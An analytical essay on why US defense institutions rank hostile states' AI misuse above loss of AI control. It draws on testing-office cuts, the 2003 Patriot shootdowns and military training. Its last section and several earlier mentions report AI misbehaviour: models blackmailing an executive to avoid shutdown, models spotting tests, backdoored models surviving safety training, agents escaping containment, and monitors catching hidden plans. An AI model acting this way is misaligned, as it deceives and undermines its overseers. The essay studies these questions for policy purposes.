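On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026). Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that covers human oversight and the disclosure of incidents.

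The proposal doesn't yet bind anyone. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI law. That sequence makes sense if Britain fears falling behind countries that don't adopt similar rules, but it also delays any cost to British companies.

### Strong words and strong measures

| Response | Main danger named | What officials did |
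|---|---|---|
| Trump's executive order, June 2 | Hostile users | Ordered tests of hacking ability and more prosecutions |
| Commerce Department letter, June 12 | Rival states' military intelligence | Required a license, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models |
| House subcommittee letter, July 31 | AI out of control, careless company | Requested a briefing |
| House Democrats' letters, August 10 | AI out of control | Requested records and testimony |
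| Hawley's investigation, September | Careless company, AI out of control | Demanded documents |
| Burnham's call, November 30 | AI out of control | Proposed an international agreement |

The measures with immediate legal force addressed threats from adversaries, while officials who named loss of control mostly asked questions or made proposals. This fits the 2026 survey, in which adversarial misuse ranked first among threats. But the comparison is partly between branches of government, and a president can issue an order in a day, while members of Congress have to start with letters and hearings. Executive agencies may also have responded to the July incidents in secret, since the NSA helps run the classified tests.

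### Whether professionals have changed their minds

The House Homeland Security Committee took an interest in AI and hacking both before and after the incidents. In November 2025, its chairman asked Dario Amodei to testify about Chinese state hackers who had used Claude for espionage, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025). In June 2026, its cybersecurity subcommittee was concerned with the spread of Chinese AI models, according to a committee statement. Eight weeks later, the subcommittee's leaders asked why an American company's models had attacked someone on their own.

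The subject did change, but each request followed the latest news. The committee could return to Chinese hackers after the next Chinese attack without having changed its view of which danger is greater. Its members are also politicians, whose priorities may differ from those of officers and intelligence analysts.

Some specialists say the incidents made loss of control a more pressing problem. After a CSIS panel on AI agents that had escaped containment, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a group that works on AI law, said the issues had "moved from theoretical to urgent in a matter of weeks." Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting and more government insight into how companies use AI internally. This suggests that people who already worked on the subject now see it as more urgent, but it doesn't show that they consider loss of control a greater danger than China.

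The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) survey closed on July 15, six days before OpenAI's disclosure. Tkeshelashvili is sure the incidents would have influenced the results, but this is untested. Verman and Karlen (2026) report in *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey* that IST later brought together people from those groups to discuss the responses it already had. IST says many respondents had already revised their predictions in the months before the survey's release, so the incidents may not fully explain any later change.

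The incidents could move the ranking either way. One officer might conclude that AI companies can't control their own agents, and rank loss of control higher. Another might reason that if agents can break into a company by accident, Chinese hackers can do much worse with them on purpose, and rank adversarial misuse higher.

IST could find out by asking the same 111 people to rank a list of threats that includes misaligned AI before and after reading a neutral account of the incidents. Suppose 20 of them added misaligned AI to their top three threats after reading it and eight dropped it. The net gain would be 11 percentage points. If people were equally likely to switch either way, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4 percent of the time. Two separate random samples of 111 people would have to differ by about 13 points to provide equally strong evidence. This design would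 measure only the effect of adding the account to respondents' existing knowledge, so it would probably understate the effect of the incidents themselves.

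## How institutional incentives shape the ranking

An AI incident can change officials' beliefs without changing their incentives. A defense official who worries about losing control of AI still has to win a budget, stay within an agency's mission, deliver programs on time and rely on companies for technical advice. These pressures could make an institution act as if the adversary threat came first, even when many people inside it disagree. Plenty of evidence shows that these pressures exist, but much less shows that they determine how institutions rank the two threats.

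### Budgets name a rival

Naming a rival helps an official explain why Congress should fund something this year. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, quotes Will Roper, then the Air Force's chief acquisition officer, who warned in 2020 of a "digital arms race with China" and added that "the only thing worse than fearing AI itself is fearing not having it." Democrats use similar language. Colin Kahl, who ran Pentagon policy early in Joe Biden's presidency, wrote a January 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article titled "America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now."

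Scharre, an analyst at CNAS, pointed out that AI spending did not match the rhetoric of an arms race. Scholars usually reserve that term for abnormally fast growth in military spending, above 10 percent a year on one definition. An outside estimate put the Pentagon's AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget.

An official who wants money to prevent AI accidents has a harder case to make than one who cites a foreign rival, because the official's own department would be at fault. Congress does sometimes fund precautions, though. In fiscal 2024 it gave the Pentagon's testing office $10.6 million to monitor more of the programs that skip the usual acquisition steps, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Officials who cite China may also simply believe that it is the greater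 danger. To isolate the effect of citing a rival, a researcher would have to compare budget requests that cite one with similar requests that don't, which Scharre does not attempt.

### Accidents without an owner

Whole agencies exist to watch adversaries, but much less of the government is assigned to AI accidents. The Pentagon's main AI office, the CDAO, describes its job as speeding up the adoption of AI and "taking calculated risks." A smaller office has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that this smaller office had filled three of its 10 authorized posts as of February 2026, citing an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress.

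The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for testing the military's AI-enabled and autonomous systems, including those bought through unusual routes, but it doesn't cover a commercial model that escapes during its developer's own tests. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount that after the Hugging Face attack, Congress and a group of state attorneys general both asked questions, and the attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. Plane crashes, by contrast, have a designated investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board.

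An official who sees a Chinese cyber operation can report it to several agencies, but one who sees a warning sign in a commercial model may have no agency to tell. Still, agencies' missions reflect earlier judgments about what matters. Congress and presidents could have made an agency responsible for accidents in commercial models, and perhaps did not because they considered the danger small. If so, the lack of a responsible agency is a result of the ranking as well as a cause.

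### Late programs and rare failures

A missed deadline embarrasses the current program manager, but a rare failure may come years later, under someone else, or never. For example, the program developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000, that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The program manager said meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the testing. Four crashes during development killed 30 service members, but the Pentagon kept the program going.

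Scharre adds that armed forces accept accidents as part of the work. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 US service members died in accidents unrelated to war, nearly a third of all service member deaths. None of this proves that delay hurts careers more than failure does. Proving that would require comparing the promotion records of managers whose programs ran late with those of managers whose programs failed in the field.

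Some respondents to the 2026 survey had the opposite complaint, that the institutions are too averse to risk. In roughly a quarter of the answers about what holds back military AI, respondents blamed slow, outdated procurement. Many also blamed the culture. One respondent described "a culture that confuses caution with control," and another wrote that tolerance for "programmatic failure" was almost zero.

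Both complaints can be right, because a program can be slow overall but hasty where haste is most dangerous. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from conception to its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. A manager who can't risk a visible failure has reason to avoid new technology and, once committed to it, to avoid a test that might go badly. Making it safer for managers to fail in tests could reduce failures in the field.

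Hegseth proposed a different remedy in November 2025, Military Times reported: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That could work if soldiers find the faults in exercises, but if a system gets its first realistic trial in a war, the acquisition risk is also the operational risk.

### Who can judge reliability

Many of the survey's respondents saw the government's inability to judge AI for itself as one of the most serious gaps. One called policymakers "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality." Others wrote that the government had invested too little in testing for years and had no reliable way to measure what the newest models can do. Several feared that companies would use their greater knowledge to shape policy. In a separate review, GAO found that the Pentagon had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce, and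 the recommendation to do so remains open.

The military is buying more AI. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded four companies contracts worth up to $800 million for military uses of their general-purpose models, according to the Stimson Center's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*.

Dependence on vendors affects the ranking because officials struggle to give weight to a danger that nobody around them can measure. A salesperson can show in an afternoon what a model does well, but finding out how often it fails under attack takes months and a skilled team. Some vendors warn officials about the danger themselves, as Anthropic did when it told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Officials without their own testers are poorly placed to check either a warning like that or a sales pitch.

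The consultancy Gladstone AI spoke to more than 200 officials, experts and AI company employees for *Defense in Depth* (2024), a report that the State Department commissioned. Some safety staff at the companies worried that perverse incentives were driving their executives' decisions. Gladstone's *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), also based on interviews, argued that a US program to build superintelligence would have to guard against Chinese espionage and sabotage as well as loss of control. Gladstone chose whom to interview and advocates strong government action, so its reports are better evidence of how insiders explain the ranking than of how many agree with it.

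About three-quarters of survey respondents rated model testing and evaluation as effective against catastrophic AI risk, a higher share than for any other measure. A year earlier, the Pentagon had sharply cut its capacity for independent oversight of weapons testing.

### The cut to the testing office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals over weapons that did not work. The armed services run most tests themselves. DOT&E checks that the tests are realistic and reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress.

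On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) traces what followed, and news reports add other counts:

| | Before the order | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts | 126, of which 106 were filled | 30 in June 2025, 45 by January 2026 |
| Civilian and military staff, by a defense official's count | 94 | About 45 |
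| Outside contractors | 100 to 200 | None at first |
| Programs under oversight | 265 | 173 |

Descriptions of the cut vary because people counted different things. Authorized civilian posts fell by 76 percent. The defense official, quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), described a cut of more than 50 percent from 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), citing GAO, puts the number of filled civilian posts at 106, well above 82, and neither article explains the gap.

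Hegseth gave his reasons in the order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the office might no longer be able to meet its legal duties and questioned whether the review existed (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren to Hegseth*, 2025). More than a year later, she and Representative Donald Norcross were still asking for the review in a letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Congress had meanwhile required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job.

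*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports former officials' views on the cut. Greg Zacharias, once the test office's chief scientist, suspected that leaders wanted to field programs such as the Golden Dome missile defense system very quickly. "No testers, no failures," he said. William LaPlante, who oversaw acquisition under Biden, said program managers and manufacturers may not admit that they tested badly. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, valued the office but called it burdensome. He said its scope had grown and scaling it back might make some sense.

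GAO found that the remaining staff had to cover more programs, including some outside their expertise, and lost access to test data for about two months. As of February 2026 they oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a fast-track acquisition route, and some feared that the services could use this route to avoid legally required tests. But part of the drop in oversight came from programs that had finished testing, merged or ended. GAO also identified a risk that undetected faults could reach troops, but did not confirm any cases. Such cases would be hard to confirm, since the office that might have documented them had lost most of its staff.

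The order weakened AI testing, although it did not mention AI. One of the two directorates that disappeared handled emerging technologies and had sponsored research on how to test AI and autonomous systems, including the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024). When the office regained some posts, most went to cyber and to space and strategic warfare. That fits a department focused on rivals, though Golden Dome could explain the growth in space posts. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that by August 2026 the office had also removed all its public reports from its website.

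An office like this can also be ignored even when it is right. In 2000 the office found the V-22 "not operationally suitable," according to Warren, but the Pentagon kept flying the aircraft.

### When a delay pays

A simple invented example shows how an office's incentives can produce a decision that its own beliefs would not support. Suppose an office can deploy an AI system now or spend a year testing it. Deploying now carries a 4 percent chance of a serious accident and a 10 percent chance that a rival gains an advantage costing 100 units. After a year's delay, the chances are 2 percent and 15 percent. If *A* is the cost of an accident, the expected costs are:

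deploy now: 0.04 × *A* + 0.10 × 100 = 0.04*A* + 10

delay: 0.02 × *A* + 0.15 × 100 = 0.02*A* + 15

If *A* is the harm from an accident, delay is better when 0.02*A* is more than 5, so *A* must be more than 250. Now suppose the office bears only a fifth of that harm, because the rest falls on civilians, allies or other commands, but its leaders take the full blame for a rival's advantage. For them, delay is better only if 0.02 × *A* ÷ 5 is more than 5, so *A* must be more than 1,250.

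If an accident would cause a loss of 600, the country should wait, because its expected loss is 34 if it deploys now and 27 if it delays. The office deploys anyway, because its own expected loss is 14.8 if it deploys and 17.4 if it waits. Its staff could agree that an accident would be six times as harmful as the rival's advantage and still recommend deploying. An institution's decisions therefore don't reliably show which danger its people fear more.

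The result depends on the numbers:

| Assumption | Accident cost at which delay pays for the country | For the office |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 250 | 1,250 |
| Delay raises the rival's chance by 2 points, not 5 | 100 | 500 |
| Delay lowers the accident risk by 1 point, not 2 | 500 | 2,500 |
| The rival's advantage costs 200 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Delay doesn't lower the accident risk | Never | Never |

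The office's threshold is higher because it bears a larger share of one loss than of the other. If it bore a fifth of both, its threshold would be 250, the same as the country's.

The assumption that delay lowers the accident risk matters most. A year's delay helps only if someone uses the time to find and fix faults. An institution that has cut its testers gains less from waiting, so deploying now looks more sensible, which can make the cut seem justified. Delay could even raise the accident risk if operators lose a year of practice with the system, as supporters of rapid fielding might argue. In that case waiting would increase both the accident risk and the threat from adversaries, and no accident would be severe enough to justify it.

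### How belief in a race erodes safety

The example also assumes the rival won't react to what the United States does. Scharre argues that it will, because a military that believes it is in a race may cut its testing short, which makes its rival hurry too. The example's figures could stand if the rival would press ahead regardless, but if American restraint slowed it even slightly, delay would do less harm than the example assumes.

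Scharre also warns that institutions under pressure can develop a distorted view of risk, a problem researchers have cited as a cause of the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Suppose the office in the example believes the accident risks are 1 percent now and 0.5 percent after a year, a quarter of the true figures. Even if it bore the whole cost of an accident, it would wait only if that cost were more than 1,000.

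His best-documented case only partly supports the argument, because the V-22's manager blamed a funding deadline rather than a rival. Budget pressure can evidently reduce safety even when no one believes they are in a race. Believing in a race probably makes that pressure harder to resist, since someone who asks for more tests can seem to be helping the enemy.

Scharre wants better testing, efforts to persuade other states to test properly, and an end to official talk of an "AI arms race," but he doesn't conclude that the United States should stop competing. He says officials trying to push AI through a slow bureaucracy might resist because they are reluctant to call it immature and may fear that talk of danger will discourage engineers from working with the military.

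### Do officials just have better evidence about adversaries?

Officials may rank adversaries first simply because they have better evidence about them. Chinese state hackers have already used an American model for espionage. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite Stanford figures showing Chinese models about 3 points behind American ones, down from 17 in 2023. They also cite a press investigation that found Russia trading combat data from Ukraine for Chinese AI capacity. Before July 2026, there was little comparable public evidence of a misaligned AI harming anyone outside a laboratory. On this view, the ranking is a reasonable response to the evidence, and incentives add nothing to the explanation.

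Institutional incentives probably explain much of the ranking, particularly in a survey that closed before the OpenAI incident became public. But what the record shows depends on who examines it.

Suppose ten hostile AI operations and ten serious AI accidents happen in a year, and the government detects eight of the operations and two of the accidents. Its leaders would see four times as much evidence of operations as of accidents, though the two were equally common. Intelligence agencies spend heavily to find out what rivals do, while the Pentagon has reduced the staff who look for faults in its own weapons. Missing evidence doesn't prove a hidden danger, since a danger may leave few traces because it is small.

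The two explanations predict different things, so researchers could separate them:

- **Change the evidence but not the incentives.** The repository of military AI failures and near-misses in the Senate's draft defense bill would come close to this. If officials gave accidents more money and attention once they could read the reports, poor evidence was part of the problem.
- **Change the incentives but not the evidence.** Researchers could give officials the same file on an AI system, with the same probabilities and costs, and tell a random half that their own office would answer for any accident. If that half chose delay more often, incentives affect the decision.
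- **Follow people who change jobs.** An officer who moves from a China desk to a testing office and soon ranks accidents higher may be responding to the new job. But the move also brings new information, so the researchers would have to ask what the officer had learned.

The incidents of summer 2026 were a rough version of the first test. They greatly improved the public evidence of misalignment, yet by December Congress had passed none of the bills introduced in response. That is what one would expect if incentives were holding institutions back, but five months is a short time for Congress to pass a bill.

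## How professional training shapes the ranking

Security professionals learn to judge danger long before they have a budget to defend. Intelligence analysts learn to study opponents, while pilots and weapons testers also learn to study accidents. If these habits last, two people with the same evidence and incentives could still rank AI risks differently.

### Capability times intent

Many defense analysts learn that a threat is capability multiplied by intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the rule to a 1958 article by the political scientist J. David Singer and says that defense circles still use it. Singer's version was:

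threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Singer was explaining how one government comes to feel threatened by another, as part of an argument about disarmament. The formula multiplies capability by intent, so the perceived threat disappears if either one falls to zero. Singer wanted to reduce capability by placing weapons in United Nations custody. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat ended instead when the Soviet Union fell and the intent disappeared.

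The rule works well for states. Britain's nuclear missiles could destroy American cities, but American planners don't worry about them because Britain has no wish to attack the United States. By the same reasoning, a very capable AI system with no hostile intent is not a threat.

The table compares three ways to score a danger, using invented numbers. Capability and intent run from 0 to 1, and severity is in units of harm.

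| Danger | Capability × hostile intent | Capability × conflicting aims | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's cyber unit | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 10% × 500 = 50 |
| The military's own misaligned AI agent | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 5% × 800 = 40 |
| Air-defense software that misreads radar tracks | 0.6 × 0 = 0 | 0.6 × 0 = 0 | 20% × 100 = 20 |

Under the traditional rule, the misaligned agent scores zero however capable it is. An analyst could instead count any aim that conflicts with the users' wishes as intent. The agent then gets a positive score, while the air-defense software still scores zero because it has no aims of its own. But the analyst has to estimate the agent's aims, and a model's good behavior in tests is weaker evidence of its aims than speeches, deployments and past behavior are of a government's intent.

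Hazard analysis multiplies likelihood by severity regardless of intent, so it covers all three dangers. The rival still ranks first in this example, but if the agent's chance of causing harm were 7 percent instead of 5, the agent would score 56 and rank above the rival.

Greenhough calls risk and threat "inherently interchangeable." The two are close when harm depends on someone choosing to cause it, because that person's capability limits how severe the harm can be and their intent largely determines how likely it is. The likelihood of an accident depends on how often a system fails, which can't be judged from intent.

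The formula can't explain the whole ranking, because professionals don't apply it to every danger. US intelligence agencies have warned about pandemics, for example, and many respondents to the 2026 survey worried about "ceding agency" to AI, though either could happen without an enemy.

### How the armed forces study accidents

Military engineers already analyze hazards under the Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, which has them rate each hazard by severity and probability. Because software failure rates are hard to calculate, they rate how much control software has over the system instead of how likely it is to fail. Software that acts on its own and could kill someone gets the most rigorous checks. This approach to software also suits neural networks.

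Military aviation has a well-established way of learning from crashes. After two Royal Air Force Tornados crashed off Scotland in July 2012, Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2012) sent investigators to secure evidence and arranged for an inquiry panel to meet within two days. A naval commander led the panel, which also included an army engineer and an air force officer. The Ministry of Defence's *Service Inquiry (SI)* (2013) explains that such inquiries look for changes to procedures or equipment that would prevent another accident.

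Engineers can also write a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Britain's *Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004) sets out a safety argument, an assessment of the risks, and ways to reduce them. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to use the system. Threat analysts, by contrast, usually look for evidence of danger before they raise an alarm.

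The US Navy applies similar discipline to submarines. After the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 men aboard, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a program that requires records proving that the parts that keep water out of a submarine meet its standards. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since then it has lost one at sea, the *Scorpion*, which SUBSAFE had not certified.

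Weapons testers are supposed to evaluate the people who use a system as well as the machine. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E (2005), describes its task as finding out how well a unit equipped with a new system can accomplish its missions. The Patriot missile is an example of what can happen when the people get less attention than the machine.

### What Patriot crews learned to trust

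During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Patriot had a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator had to approve each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system fired unless an operator stopped it. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked much lower, in crowded and confusing airspace, and its operators had few ways to influence an automatic engagement.

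Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. When the Army fielded the system in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for crews to control each step of an engagement, so they switched to automatic mode. The Army came out of the war very confident in the system, and then staffed it with less experienced crews and gave them less training.

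Much of what Patriot crews learned concerned the enemy. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. As a result, some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had weakened.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Operational tests had already shown that the software could misidentify aircraft, but operator training never covered this. Crews practiced set drills instead of difficult judgments. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

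### Two shootdowns

On the night of March 22, 2003, a Tornado jet was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew believed the missile was coming straight at them and fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

The British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found eight contributory factors. The aircraft's identification transponder had failed without warning the crew. The battery lacked one set of identification codes, and much of its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. The computer's criteria for recognizing a missile were too broad because they covered many types from around the world.

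Training also contributed to the Patriot crew's decision to shoot down the Tornado. The crew had learned to recognize general threats, but their training gave little attention to Iraq's weapons or to false alarms. The inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide whether to fire, while Hawley's 2007 report puts it at less than ten seconds. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

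After this accident, commanders began keeping launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before a battery fired. On April 2, a battery near Karbala reported an incoming missile, and a second battery seemed to confirm it. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the official summary, which found that the reports had made operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. Hawley writes that radar interference had produced a false track.

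The officer in charge at the command center ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the officer only wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The missile found the F/A-18 with its own seeker, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The official summary says the command center ordered the launch. If Hawley is right, the safeguard failed because it depended on an officer remembering what the automation would do next.

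Both shootdowns happened in a war with very few enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, counted nine Patriot engagements of ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. The two mistaken shootdowns were about 0.005 percent of those flights but 18 percent of Patriot's 11 engagements. A system can therefore be right about almost every friendly aircraft even when a large share of the targets it fires on are friendly.

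Trusting the automation also had benefits. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defense a substantial success because the ballistic missiles it engaged caused no damage or deaths. Crews who questioned every warning might have let a missile through. The board thought largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but work poorly in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control.

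### What the Army changed

Investigators drew different conclusions from the same events. US Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed procedures, fired in "perceived self-defense" and not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That finding is fair to the crew, but it isn't very reassuring, because the procedures and training were part of the problem.

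The Army added more oversight of firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught operators to question how the computer had classified a target. The Air Force also took control of decisions to fire, and still had it when Hawley wrote in 2017. But the Army had not substantially lengthened training, and crews still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

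The problem was hard to correct. In a later test of new Patriot software, Hawley's team saw mistaken shootdowns of friendly aircraft and many of the same human errors as in 2003. Army evaluators concluded that operating the new software took more skill than training to the Army's standard provided. They could require the developers to submit a plan for fixing equipment faults, but they had no authority to make the training commands fix the training.

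Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he had warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper and his later accounts partly vindicate that warning. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board independently support his main point about trust and training.

US forces have made similar mistakes since. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a Navy F/A-18, and *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that an investigation blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. In December 2026 an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 in the Middle East. The military was still investigating when *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting."

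In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley contrasts Patriot units with nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks, where crews stay wary even when everything seems to be working. Some of these organizations had to develop subcultures at odds with their own services. The US military therefore knows how to teach people to take accidents seriously, but it doesn't do so equally well everywhere.

### Teaching officers about AI

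The Pentagon's 2020 AI education strategy divided personnel into six groups by role, such as leading, building or using AI, and set different learning goals for each. The Army War College Press study *Trusting AI* (Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues, 2023) argues that almost everyone in the profession will need some knowledge of AI and data because, unlike the atomic bomb, AI will affect too many jobs for a few specialists to manage.

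They want officers to learn about command responsibility, governance and relations with industry as well as the technology. They also worry about people handing functions to machines whose outputs nobody can explain. In their summary, they present this mainly as a danger to the military profession, which could lose authority to outsiders and then lose the public's trust. The danger they describe is close to gradual loss of control, but it doesn't require a misaligned system.

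*Trust but Verify* (Perry, 2026), a paper from an Air Force fellowship, comes closer to addressing misalignment. Perry writes that the military trains its leaders to trust people but not machines, and proposes that commanders assess language models as they would junior lieutenants, looking at each model's character, competence and control. Character includes "algorithmic intent" and whether the model fits military values. Control means that people can understand, check and override the model.

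Comparing an AI system to a lieutenant gives officers a familiar way to think about the system's aims, but it can mislead them. A commander knows roughly what motivates a young officer and can watch how that officer behaves over months of working together. A language model's aims are harder to infer, even from good test results.

Perry ranks models by a weighted score, which can also hide a weakness in one quality. If the three qualities count equally, a model that scores 0.30 for character, 0.95 for competence and 0.70 for control has the same average as a model that scores 0.65 on all three. A commander who saw only the average could not tell that the first model might have dangerous aims. A minimum score for each quality would prevent this.

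One officer's paper can't show what most officers learn, though Perry has since become head of a Joint Staff division whose work includes strategic risk assessment.

The 2026 survey suggests that practitioners want much more education about AI. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked what would help or hinder the military's integration of AI, respondents mentioned people's knowledge and skills more often than anything else. One called an "AI-literate military workforce" the most important factor. Another thought the military that learned fastest would beat one with slightly better AI. But one respondent thought success would depend less on talent than on how the military organizes its data.

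The question was about using AI successfully, so these answers don't show that respondents wanted more teaching about misalignment. Better education could also move the ranking in either direction, because officers may worry more about accidents after learning how models fail, or more about a rival's models after learning what models can do. Some respondents thought their community overestimated AI's abilities in some areas and underestimated them in others. A good course could correct these misjudgments without making anyone more fearful overall.

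### Does training cause the ranking?

The Patriot inquiries are good evidence that training affects how people respond to a machine's warning. They are much weaker evidence of how officials rank dangers when they have time to think, because the crews thought a missile was about to hit them and weren't comparing a misaligned system with a hostile state.

Surveys can't establish whether training shapes the ranking either. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues set out to describe opinions and did not test their causes, and most of their respondents had already chosen to work on AI. A difference between two professions could come from their training, the kind of people who join, or their daily work.

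Training and self-selection can both contribute to a gap between professions. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 percent of weapons testers put AI accidents among their top three dangers, compared with 20 percent of intelligence analysts. If 30 percent of the testers and 20 percent of the analysts already held this view as recruits, self-selection would account for half of the 20-point gap.

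The other 10 points could come from training or from the job, where testers routinely see systems fail. Surveying people who trained as testers but now work elsewhere could help separate the two. If 34 percent of them put AI accidents in their top three, training would account for about four points and the job for about six. This assumes that analysts' views stayed the same and that testers who left resemble those who stayed. A war college could avoid some of these assumptions by randomly choosing which students take a course on AI accidents first and comparing their rankings with those of students still waiting.

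Training probably has some effect, especially on whether people think of an accident as a security threat. But institutions also decide what to teach. The Army had Hawley's warning 11 years before the shootdowns, and its own inquiry later identified what was wrong with the training. Personnel rules and divided authority still kept the Army from making many of the changes he recommended. Some of the apparent influence of training may therefore come from institutional incentives.

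## What safety advocates have tried with defense institutions

Hawley's warning about Patriot changed little, even though he worked for the Army. Most people who want defense institutions to prepare for loss of control are outsiders, and they warn of a failure that no military is known to have suffered.

Some safety advocates present misalignment as a fault that will cause military missions to fail. Others want officials to treat loss of control as a security threat alongside China and terrorism. Others argue that a race to superintelligence would harm even the country that won it.

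### A fault that loses missions

CNAS wrote *Off Target* for readers who already want to move fast. *Off Target* answers the Pentagon's case for speed by arguing that weak capability used to limit what the military could do with AI, but a lack of trust increasingly will. A planning model is more valuable when it connects to command systems, as is a cyber model with direct access to the internet, but commanders will isolate models they can't rely on. On this view, alignment is part of the competition with China because a country that neglects it may own powerful systems it doesn't dare to use.

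The argument works only if commanders can tell which models to distrust. If a misaligned model passes its tests, they will connect it and benefit from it until it fails. CNAS also has little to offer an official who expects a rival to field unreliable systems first and win with them.

CNAS draws its evidence mainly from experiments on commercial models. In one, Anthropic gave models access to a fictional company's email, where they learned of an executive's affair. Leading models regularly blackmailed the executive to avoid being shut down. CNAS concedes that critics had reason to call such scenarios unrealistic, and that models have behaved better in ordinary use.

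The evidence about testing is more troubling for a military. On some alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model linked to this awareness, the model misbehaved more. In another experiment, Anthropic trained models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared. Those models passed standard safety evaluations, and further safety training didn't remove the hidden behavior.

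Military work may add to the problem. Companies have often trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but an intelligence agency needs a model that withholds secrets from users without clearance, and may need it to help deceive an enemy. Developers would have to teach the model to help with deception only when authorized.

The most concrete of CNAS's eight recommendations is an exercise in which a red team plays a misaligned model. Its members get the access the model would have, such as email or code, and try to do harm without the safeguards catching them. CNAS also wants the government to hire alignment specialists, build test environments that resemble real military networks, and buy from at least two independent developers so that one company's model can check another's.

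It warns procurement officials against penalizing models that reveal plans to deceive. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors sometimes catch such plans there. Developers may respond to penalties by training models to hide the plans.

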